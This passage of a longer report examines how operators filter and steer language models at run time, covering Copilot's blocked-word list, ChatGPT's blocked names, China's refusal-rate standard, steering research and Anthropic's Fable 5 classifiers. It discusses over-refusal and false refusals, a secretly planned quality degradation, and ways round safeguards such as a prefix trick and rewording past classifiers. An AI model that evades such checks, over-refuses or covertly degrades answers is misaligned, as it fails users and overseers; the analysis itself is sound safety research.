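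## Word lists on prompts and replies: Copilot, ChatGPT and China's standard

Training never removes all unwanted behaviour, so operators also check prompts and replies while a model is in use. One of the simplest checks uses a list of words, like the C4 filter. A match now stops a reply that someone is waiting for, often without explanation, rather than deleting a page from the training data as it did in C4.

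### Copilot's hashed list

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Its first version ran on OpenAI's model Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how prompts could make Codex write racist and demeaning code comments, and suggests filtering the output as one possible remedy.

Copilot came with a list of 1,170 blocked words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded it with a program he wrote in August 2021. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list applied to the programmer's input as well as to Copilot's output. It contained offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users from offensive text.

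GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are numbers computed from text. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, reproduces the calculation. It starts with t = 352,960,512 and, for each character c of the word, computes

t ← (33 × t) XOR c,

keeping only the last 32 binary digits. XOR compares two numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Nobody can read a word directly from its hash, but anyone can hash a whole dictionary and look for matches. Websites make this harder for passwords by adding a different random string to each one before hashing it. Copilot's list had no such protection, so one pass through a dictionary tested every entry at once.

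Different words can have the same hash, but this rarely happens by accident. A hash can take about 4.3 billion values, so if hashes are evenly spread, an unlisted word has about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of matching one of the 1,170 entries. The false positives therefore came from the choice of words rather than from hashing.

GitHub explains that Copilot truncates or discards a response that fails its filter for toxic language. In a later discussion on GitHub's forum, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user reported that Copilot stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex", and called this unexpected and undocumented. Someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender are basic categories in their data. Another user suggested avoiding such problems by putting "x_" in front of the word, which should also work for a slur if it works for "gender".

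A false positive does more harm when the filter checks the input, because one word can block suggestions for many unrelated lines. Suppose Copilot reads the 100 lines before the cursor, and line 20 of a file defines a "gender" column in a patient database. The programmer would get no suggestions from line 21 to line 120, even for the patient's phone number and appointment dates.

These complaints don't show how often the problem occurs, and a suggestion can fail to appear for other reasons. GitHub does not appear to have answered them publicly. As of July 2026, GitHub's documentation defines content filtering as a system that scans prompts and responses and blocks harmful, offensive or insecure content. A programmer can't tell from this definition whether "gender" is still a problem.

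### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that it displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, forcing the user to start a new one. *Not Just 'David Mayer'* (404 Media) found that the same thing happened with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI soon fixed the error for "David Mayer", but *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (The Independent) reported that several other names, including "David Faber", still caused it.

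The model itself would apparently have written the name. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT would discuss David Mayer de Rothschild as "David de Rothschild", but crashed when it started to write "David Mayer". In the online discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a user asked ChatGPT about Akhmed Chatayev, a terrorist said to have used the name as an alias. ChatGPT wrote Chatayev's real name repeatedly, then stopped with the error when it came to his aliases. The user had not typed "David Mayer", so a filter must have been checking the reply as the model wrote it.

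OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools mistakenly flagged the name. Mind Matters quotes a further statement that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. These statements explain the type of tool, but not why it flagged this name or why the other names remained blocked.

One theory was that the people concerned had asked OpenAI to restrict information about them. Guido Scorza, whose name was also blocked, sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority, and Zittrain has spoken about the "right to be forgotten". But David Mayer de Rothschild told the Guardian that he had made no such request. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, did not stop the chatbot, so a lawsuit alone was not enough to put a name on the list.

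Even if a request for privacy is justified, blocking a name is a poor way to carry it out. Suppose 500 people share a name and users mention each of them equally often. If one of them asks for privacy and the operator blocks the name, only 1 in 500 blocked replies concerns that person, a precision of 0.2%. Most of the replies about that person may also be harmless, since someone who objects to a false accusation may not mind appearing in a list of authors. The filter can also miss replies about that person, because users can ask about them by another version of their name or by their job.

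*Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. The article also points out that someone could stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by adding a blocked name to it, so a filter meant to protect one person's privacy would let strangers block unrelated material.

### China's keyword libraries and refusal tests

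Chinese providers have official guidance on how large a word list should be and how often a model may wrongly refuse a question. TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It covers how providers should assess their services before registering them with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The main figures are the same in both versions.

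| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week |
| Each source of training data | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Questions to refuse | A bank of at least 500; the model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more |
| Questions to answer | A bank of at least 500; the model may refuse at most 5% of a random sample of 300 or more |

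The keyword library has to cover 17 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to spreading pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine concern discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500, so providers can decide how to distribute the other 7,500.

The figure of 10,000 was only a recommendation in 2024, and a provider that ignored it could still meet the requirements overall. The 2025 standard puts it in an appendix of reference methods, along with the test banks and the two refusal rates. The main text of both documents includes the 5% limit on training sources and the rule that a service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

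The source limit can remove a lot of acceptable text, because a source may be a whole website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If 6,000 of a website's 100,000 pages contain prohibited material, the provider must leave out the whole site, including 94,000 acceptable pages. This filter is much coarser than C4's, which judged each page separately. If only 4,000 of the pages contain prohibited material, the provider may use the site but must still filter its pages.

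### What the refusal tests miss

The two refusal rates limit both kinds of error, so a model can't pass both tests by refusing everything or by answering everything. It has to refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and at most 15 of 300 that it should answer.

The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects close to the prohibited ones, such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A crude filter is most likely to make mistakes on these subjects, so the test is harder than one about cooking or algebra.

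But a model could refuse every question about gender and still pass. The bank needs only 20 questions on each subject, which is 4% of a 500-question bank. A sample of 300 would then contain about 12 questions on gender, so a model that answered everything else would probably stay within the limit of 15 refusals.

The 2025 standard also leaves unclear whether a block by the keyword filter counts as a refusal. It requires providers to screen what users type with keywords, classifiers or other means. But the refusal test concerns the model, and the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. If testers bypass the screening, they won't count the acceptable questions it blocks. If the filter blocks 5% of acceptable questions and the model independently refuses 5%, 9.75% would go unanswered.

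The results also don't show how many acceptable questions the service refuses in ordinary use. If one question in 1,000 were prohibited and a service only just met both limits, about 2% of the questions it refused would be prohibited ones. The real rate of wrongful refusals is probably much lower than the limit, since most users don't ask about such sensitive subjects. Providers may also write their own questions and, under the 2024 rules, carry out the assessment themselves, so they have an incentive to choose easy questions.

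A user can lose access to the whole service after repeated false positives. TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending service if a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. A word list's mistakes aren't random, so a student who asks three questions about the same historical event may use the same listed word each time. If a filter instead wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable questions at random, three given questions in a row would all be flagged only once in 8,000 cases. The 2025 standard dropped the fixed numbers and lets providers set their own limit, which they must announce to users.

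### Who can see and correct the list

The three cases differ in how easily an outsider can find a mistake and get it corrected.

| Case | How the operator kept the list | What outsiders could find out | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | With the product, as hashes | All or most entries, after decoding | Users complained on a public forum, but GitHub does not appear to have answered |
| ChatGPT | Privately | Single names, by trying them | OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" about a week after the first reports, but not several other names |
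| Chinese services | Each provider compiles its own | The categories and minimum size, from the standard | Providers should update the list weekly and must accept complaints |

The Copilot list was the easiest to study as a whole, although GitHub had tried to hide the words. Dolan-Gavitt could find "Palestine" on it without waiting for a programmer to trigger the block. With ChatGPT, users could find a blocked name only by guessing it. The Chinese rules require a complaints procedure with a time limit. As far as the public record shows, the other two cases had no such procedure. But a user who doesn't know which word caused a block may struggle to complain about it.

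A public list would make such errors easier to correct, but it would also help people evade the filter. In a case like ChatGPT's, it could also harm people who had asked for privacy by drawing attention to them. An operator could avoid both problems by keeping the list private, telling users when a word filter has blocked a reply, and letting them appeal.

### Why operators keep using word lists

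Word lists need little computing power, which matters even more here than in training because code suggestions have to appear while someone types and some models run on a phone. A program can check a 500-word reply against a hashed list with only about 500 lookups. The 2025 standard requires such devices to have a security module that checks generated text with keyword libraries or similar technology.

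A word list also treats the same word the same way every time, so an operator can test a new entry with one prompt. A trained classifier, such as those on Claude Fable 5, takes context into account and could let the teacher's class list through while blocking a false accusation against someone with the same name. But it can't guarantee that a name will never appear, and a company that has promised to remove a name may want that guarantee.

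An operator can also add or delete a word in minutes if the list is on its own servers, which makes a word list useful in an emergency. Updating lists stored on phones and other devices takes longer, because an offline device keeps its old list until it reconnects. The operator also has to know about a mistake before it can fix it, and the delay in the ChatGPT case probably came more from finding the error and deciding what to do about it than from editing the list.

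Activation steering would be a poor substitute for a word list where an operator needs to block an exact string. Steering away from a person's name could make the model less likely to write it, but would not guarantee that it never appears, and might also affect similar names. Steering is better suited to behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as flattery or a hostile tone, which a word list can hardly detect.

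## Steering open models at run time: gains and side effects

Researchers often test steering on toxicity. Li and colleagues trained models on extra toxic text before steering them, but most researchers start with a finished open model. They don't filter its training data, prompts or replies, so any loss of fluency or knowledge comes from the steering.

### Matching the activations of harmless text

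Adding the difference in means to the activations of toxic text gives them the same average as those of harmless text, but not necessarily the same spread. Suppose one activation is 1, 3 and 5 on three toxic sentences and 2, 3 and 4 on three harmless ones. Both sets average 3, so the difference is zero and adding it changes nothing. Halving each toxic value and then adding 1.5 turns the first set into the second.

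Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, build a method called LinEAS on this idea. They multiply each number z in the chosen activations by a factor ω and add a constant b:

T(z) = ωz + b.

To find the factors and constants, the researchers run 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences through the model. For each number, they sort its steered values on the toxic sentences, separately sort its original values on the harmless ones, pair the two lists in order and average the squared differences. In the example, this average is 2/3 before steering and 0 afterwards. The training loss is the sum of these averages over every number and layer.

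LinEAS fits the changes to all layers at once. Earlier methods fitted the change to each layer separately, as if the other layers would stay fixed. But steering one layer changes the next layer's input, so changes fitted separately may not work well together.

The researchers tested four models on 2,546 prompts designed to draw out toxic text and used a classifier to judge the replies. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. In the table, contrastive activation addition means adding the difference of mean activations. Lin-AcT is an earlier method that fits the same kind of change as LinEAS, but one layer at a time. The prompt listed there is an instruction to continue the text in a non-toxic way.

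| Method | Toxic replies, Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity | MMLU | Toxic replies, Qwen 7B | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13.4% | 14.8 | 53.0% | 25.2% | 10.7 | 74.3% |
| Prompt | 12.3% | 14.8 | 53.2% | 21.2% | 10.7 | 74.2% |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 15.4 | 52.6% | 6.6% | 10.7 | 74.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition, middle layer | 14.0% | 14.9 | 51.5% | 22.3% | 10.7 | 73.5% |
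| Contrastive activation addition, every layer | 2.4% | 23.5 | 26.9% | 9.3% | 12.8 | 48.6% |
| Inference-time intervention | 7.2% | 14.0 | 52.8% | 20.7% | 9.6 | 74.2% |
| Lin-AcT | 7.8% | 14.8 | 52.4% | 16.0% | 10.8 | 73.6% |
| LinEAS | 4.0% | 15.5 | 52.2% | 15.4% | 10.8 | 73.6% |

Adding the difference of means at every layer produced the least toxic text of any steering method, but it reduced Gemma's MMLU score almost to the level of random guessing. On DeepSeek-7B, it cut toxic replies to 0.3% but raised perplexity above 1,000. Because nonsense is rarely toxic, the most destructive method would have ranked best if toxicity were the only measure.

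LinEAS lowered toxicity while reducing MMLU scores by about a point or less. Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as often on par with fine-tuning, but on this test fine-tuning did better on all four models, by a wide margin on three. The comparison favours fine-tuning because the classifier that judged the test also provided fine-tuning's reward. Fine-tuning took 99 minutes, while LinEAS took about nine.

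Changing fewer activations reduced the damage. The researchers added a penalty that pulls each ω towards 1 and each b towards 0, which leaves most activations as they were. On Qwen 7B, steering about 1% of the activations kept toxicity as low as steering all of them, and improved perplexity and MMLU. Training for ten times as many steps gradually made the model worse.

An operator may also want to steer on more than one subject at once. When the researchers combined separately trained changes for pairs of subjects, such as elephants and football, both subjects appeared in 19% of the stories with LinEAS and 1.3% with Lin-AcT. Asking for both in the prompt instead worked 17% of the time.

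### Deciding when to steer

All these methods change every reply, including those that would not have been toxic. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) adds a test that decides whether to steer. The method uses one vector to recognise prompts the model should refuse and another to make it refuse.

To get the refusal vector, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 openings typical of refusals or of compliant answers. They recorded the activations on these openings and used the direction along which the activations varied most as the vector. For the condition vector c, they did the same with 4,050 harmful prompts (90 in each of 45 categories) and 4,050 ordinary ones, but averaged the activations over the whole prompt.

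While the model runs, the method measures how closely the activation h lines up with c:

s = |h·c| / (|h||c|).

If s crosses a threshold, the method adds the refusal vector for the rest of the reply. An automatic search picks the layer and threshold with the best F1 score. It also picks which side of the threshold counts as harmful, since this differs between layers. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the method checks s at layer 7 and adds the vector when s is below 0.048.

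The researchers tested this on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Adding the refusal vector without the test made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. With the test, they refused about as selectively as Llama 2 Chat 13B, a model trained to be safe, which refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

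The condition is a classifier, however, so like a filter it produces mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, steering Qwen adds about 450 refusals of harmful prompts and 22,000 refusals of harmless ones, or about 49 wrong refusals for each correct one. The harmless prompts in this test were ordinary instructions, such as a question about which countries use the euro. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would probably trigger the condition more often.

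Lee and colleagues can combine several conditions, so that a model refuses hate speech or legal questions but answers everything else. Each added condition brings its own false positives. If five conditions each wrongly triggered on 1% of prompts, independently, together they would wrongly trigger on 4.9%. The researchers can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest. In their tests, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

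### Steering each token by a different amount

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a graded one for each token. Their classifier learns from only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. Activations have so many dimensions that a classifier could separate 64 examples perfectly using chance differences, so the researchers first reduce the activations to the five directions along which the examples vary most. They also average the activations over each sentence, because the sentences have no labels showing which tokens make them toxic.

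This gate works with different steering methods. The July 2026 version of the paper compares each method at the strength that gives the least toxic text without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3% of its original value. The table shows toxicity on the same prompts that Rodríguez and colleagues used. The unsteered scores differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within each table are reliable.

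| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Conditional activation steering | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Contrastive activation addition with gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Inference-time intervention with gate | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
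| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

The gate reduced toxicity for every method on every model, but conditional steering does not always beat plain steering. On Gemma, all three ungated methods beat conditional activation steering by a wide margin. On the larger Qwen model, conditional activation steering left the MMLU score intact, while gated contrastive activation addition lowered it by about a point.

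The gate depends on its classifier. If the classifier can't tell toxic text from neutral text, it scores every token near 0.5, and the gate steers every token at about half strength. The researchers count this as an advantage because the result is no worse than ordinary steering, but the gate then no longer protects harmless text from being steered.

To show the effect without printing offensive text, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the ungated models switched to computer code or a Chinese historical text, while the gated models continued the story, even at twice the steering strength. When the prompt concerned a monkey that loves bananas, the gate activated correctly and the models avoided the fruit, but none of the three printed replies was a refusal. One described eating cheese for every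 hour of work on a project, and another turned into file names.

### Safe answers instead of refusals

Refusing is sometimes the wrong response, even when the subject is dangerous. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a character in a crime game, who has to talk about things that a general filter would block. The method aims for a safe reply that stays on topic. For each category of harm, it subtracts the mean activation on unsafe text from the mean on safe text, and adds the resulting vector at one layer.

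The researchers tried two kinds of safe text: harmless questions that GPT-4 wrote to match the harmful ones, and ordinary instructions on any subject. The table gives the best results for Llama-3-8B. Higher scores are better for helpfulness and coherence.

| Harm category | Safe text | Unsafe replies | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Matching questions | 87.5% → 0% | 0.54 → 0.65 | 2.45 → 1.44 |
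| Adult content | Ordinary instructions | 87.5% → 0% | 0.87 → 1.00 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | Matching questions | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | Ordinary instructions | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | Matching questions | 80% → 0% | 1.07 → 0.50 | 2.93 → 1.95 |
| Physical harm | Ordinary instructions | 80% → 0% | 1.25 → 0.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

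Replies were more coherent when the safe text was unrelated to the harm. This is surprising, since using safe questions on the same topic should cancel out the topic and leave only the harm. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a model may represent harmful and harmless text on the same topic so similarly that the difference between them is of little use. But the unsteered scores differ between the two experiments, so something other than the safe text may have changed.

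The drop to zero unsafe replies should also be read with some caution. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test of 40 questions per category. A model that gave no unsafe replies to 40 questions could still have a true rate of about 7%. On the older Llama-2-7B, steering with matching questions at best lowered unsafe replies about physical harm from 80% to 55%.

These questions all come from harmful categories, so the scores don't measure how the vectors affect unrelated requests. If the maker of the crime game steered every reply away from one category, they would need to test the effect on ordinary dialogue. To steer only the relevant requests, an operator would need a classifier to recognise them.

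### Removing false refusals

Operators can also use steering to make a model refuse less, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, declined to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) look for a direction to ablate that would remove such false refusals while keeping the justified ones.

They computed two vectors. The true-refusal vector r is the difference in mean activation between harmful and ordinary prompts, and the false-refusal vector w is the difference between alarming but harmless prompts and ordinary ones. Ablating w made Llama 2 7B Chat answer every alarming but harmless prompt in the main test, but it also raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 2% to 46%. The two directions evidently overlapped. The researchers therefore removed from w the part that lies along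 r, after scaling r to length 1:

w' = w − λ(w·r)r.

If r is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), setting λ to 1 gives w' = (0, 0.8). Ablating w' leaves the activation's component along r unchanged. A smaller λ leaves some overlap between w' and r, so the model answers more borderline requests but becomes more likely to answer harmful ones.

The table shows the results with λ = 1. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set designed to provoke false refusals.

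| Model | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% | 52.9% → 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% | 66.9% → 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% | 47.6% → 47.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% | 53.6% → 53.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% | 63.8% → 63.4% |

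Wang and colleagues call the effect on justified refusals minimal, but three of the five models answered more harmful prompts, and the same three did so again on a separate set of 100. The rise from 1.6% to 5.4% is only about five more answers out of 128. An increase of that size could matter to an operator with millions of users, but the test has too few prompts to show whether it is real.

The benefit also varied with the type of prompt. The researchers built the vector from OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and the share of new prompts from that set that Llama 2 7B answered rose by 51 percentage points. On OKTest, another collection of harmless prompts, the gain was only six points, although the model had refused 41% of them before steering. Llama 2 70B gained 26 points on OR-Bench-Hard and lost one on OKTest. An operator who tested only the type of prompt used to build the vector would overestimate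 how much it helps.

The paper also compares this method with SCAN, which uses a classifier to tell harmful prompts from those that only look harmful. With SCAN, Llama 2 7B answered 91.8% of the harmless prompts in a third test, compared with 85.2% after ablation. But it also answered 6.5% of the harmful ones, compared with none after ablation, and scored lower on MMLU (40.5% against 47.2%). The SCAN figures come from that method's own paper, so the conditions may differ. SCAN also takes extra computation for every reply, whereas an operator can write the ablation into the model's weights once.

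### Changes in other behaviours

MMLU and perplexity say little about whether a steered model has become more flattering or more biased. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with five methods and checked 17 datasets for changes in behaviours they had not aimed at. They summarise these side effects as

E = √[(d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n],

where each d is the change in score on one of the other datasets. Squaring gives large changes more weight. Changes of 1, 1, 1 and 9 points give an E of 4.6, although their average is 3. The measure also counts improvements, so a high E means that steering was imprecise and not necessarily that the model got worse.

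Steering barely affected reasoning, with side effects below 2% whatever the researchers steered. Social behaviours, such as flattery and favouring certain brands, changed most, as did moral and political judgments. The largest decline in a social behaviour was 76%. A developer who tested only with exam questions would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

Some side effects were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning. Models steered to comply with harmful requests also became more flattering and more likely to prolong conversations. That experiment is more relevant to methods that remove refusals, such as the ablation above, than to methods that add them.

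The methods were also unreliable across models. Siu and colleagues score bias reduction by dividing the improvement by the side effects, so a higher ratio is better. Contrastive activation addition scored 4.14 on Llama, −0.41 on Gemma and −0.05 on Qwen. The measure of side effects is never negative, so a negative ratio means that steering made the bias worse. Results were more consistent across sizes of the same model, so a test on a small Qwen model was a fair guide to which methods would work best on a larger one.

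Two precautions reduced side effects. First, the researchers normally discarded directions that strongly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this check, side effects increased sharply in most cases, often more than doubling. The second precaution was conditional steering, which, without the check, was about as effective as unconditional steering and had fewer side effects. It did poorly against bias, however, probably because questions about bias resemble the ordinary instructions that the researchers used to set the threshold, so the condition triggered too often. Even conditional steering against hallucination made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

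### Vectors that carry misalignment

A steering vector may contain more than its label suggests. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same coding requests. They then steered the original model with the mean difference in activations, scaled to three times its natural size. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful and coherent answer to direct harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

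| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering did more harm than the fine-tuning that produced the vector. This is less surprising given that the researchers tripled the difference. The test used requests for harmful material, whereas the original work on emergent misalignment found bad answers to innocent questions. A model that answers harmful requests has lost some of its refusals, which is a narrower failure.

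In a separate series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a steering strength of 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. At the highest strength, only four of 313 replies were coherent enough to count, so an operator who saw only the zero rate might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

Cao and colleagues do not conclude that steering is unsafe in itself, because vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable rise in harmful answers. The practical danger is that an operator might reuse a vector from someone else's fine-tuned model without knowing what else that model learned. Cao and colleagues also summarise earlier studies in which steering towards harmless concepts, or along directions from a sparse autoencoder, weakened refusals. Operators therefore need to test refusals after any steering, even if its purpose is unrelated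 to safety.

### Steering and filtering on the same prompts

None of these seven papers compares steering with a content filter on the same prompts in its main experiments. Such a test would be simple for refusals, because the condition that Lee and colleagues use is already a classifier. An operator could return a fixed refusal whenever it triggers. This filter would have the same false positives as steering, but it would refuse every time it triggered, while steering can be too weak to produce a refusal. Steering is more useful when the operator wants a different reply instead of a refusal.

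The LinEAS results can illustrate such a comparison. Of 1,000 replies from the unsteered Qwen 7B to the toxicity prompts, about 252 would be toxic. A hypothetical filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would withhold 227 of these and 37 harmless replies, so 25 toxic replies would reach users. Steering with LinEAS would withhold nothing, but 154 replies would still be toxic, and all 1,000 would come from a slightly weaker model.

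An operator can also use both steering and a filter, as Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5. If the filter worked equally well on the steered replies, it would withhold 181 replies instead of 264 and let through 15 toxic ones instead of 25.

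## Claude Fable 5: visible classifiers and a hidden steering safeguard

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of safeguard. Classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities, and openly passed them to a weaker model. If a user asked for help building frontier AI models, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's answers without telling the user, and named steering vectors as one possible method. It gave up this hidden safeguard within days, and has revised the classifiers several times since the launch.

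Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted. A difference between their scores on the same test is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much those safeguards lower performance. Such a measure is rarely available for a commercial model.

### From text classifiers to activation probes

The visible safeguards are based on a system that Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a set of rules for which content to allow or block. Developers use the rules to produce training examples, then train a classifier on them. To change what the classifier blocks, they rewrite the rules, produce new examples and retrain it.

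The 2025 version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals. With so few refusals, another sample could easily have shown an increase of 0.2 or 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, because they were also language models, trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the January 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues put an activation probe that uses little compute in front of the main classifier. They tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded the classifiers' verdicts without blocking anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

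Out of a million exchanges, then, the probe clears 945,000 and flags 55,000, and the system refuses 500. More than 99% of the probe's flags don't lead to a refusal. A false positive at the first stage only adds some computation, though the same rate would be terrible for a filter that blocked everything it flagged. A miss is more serious, because the second stage only checks exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%.

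Cunningham and colleagues report a compute overhead of 3.5% relative to the previous generation of classifiers. The 23.7% figure is relative to the model itself. If the new system needs 3.5% of the computation that the old one did, and the old one added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces screening in stages to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which rejected most of the negatives with little computation and saved the heavier computation for unclear cases. The paper also cites evidence that probes stop requests written in cipher better than language-model classifiers do. This is probably because the main model has to decode such a request to answer it, so the meaning appears in its activations even when the text looks like gibberish.

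### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes the same two stages for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines what the probe flags. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks where the model uses tools, because it considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse. One outside tester, 10a Labs, found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared, not only to risky keywords.

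Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which is training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. They add to older classifiers that block clearly harmful chemical and biological requests on all of Anthropic's recent frontier models.

In Anthropic's own apps, the most recent Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers a blocked request instead of Fable, and a notice names the model. Businesses that use the API get this fallback only if they ask for it. Otherwise, Anthropic returns a reason for the block, with a category. This is much more informative than ChatGPT's message about "David Mayer", which gave users no hint of what had gone wrong.

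A false positive hurts the user less when it leads to fallback instead of a refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a model that had recently been Anthropic's best generally available one. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 on 10 June was in about the same position as a week earlier. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to defend its broad classifiers. It says the alternative was to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months while it made the classifiers more precise.

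The argument works best for single questions. On long tasks, a single flag can cause the weaker model to do the rest of the work, including parts that have nothing to do with security. The risk of a false flag also grows with each step. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of steps, independently, a single question has a 0.5% chance of being sent to the weaker model, while a 50-step task has a 22% chance. An operator who measured false positives only on short chats would badly underestimate the effect on programmers who let the model work alone for hours.

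### The safety margin

Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and people can reword a request to get past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company allows for this by setting its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

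Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, harmful requests score at least 0.7, and rewording can lower a score by up to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, any harmful request that scores below 0.9 can be reworded to pass. A threshold of 0.5 catches them all, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The threshold has to be even lower if people get better at rewording.

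Because of the margin, someone who gets just past the classifier may obtain only content from the probably harmless band. Anthropic puts the Fable 5 bypasses reported by the end of June in this minor category.

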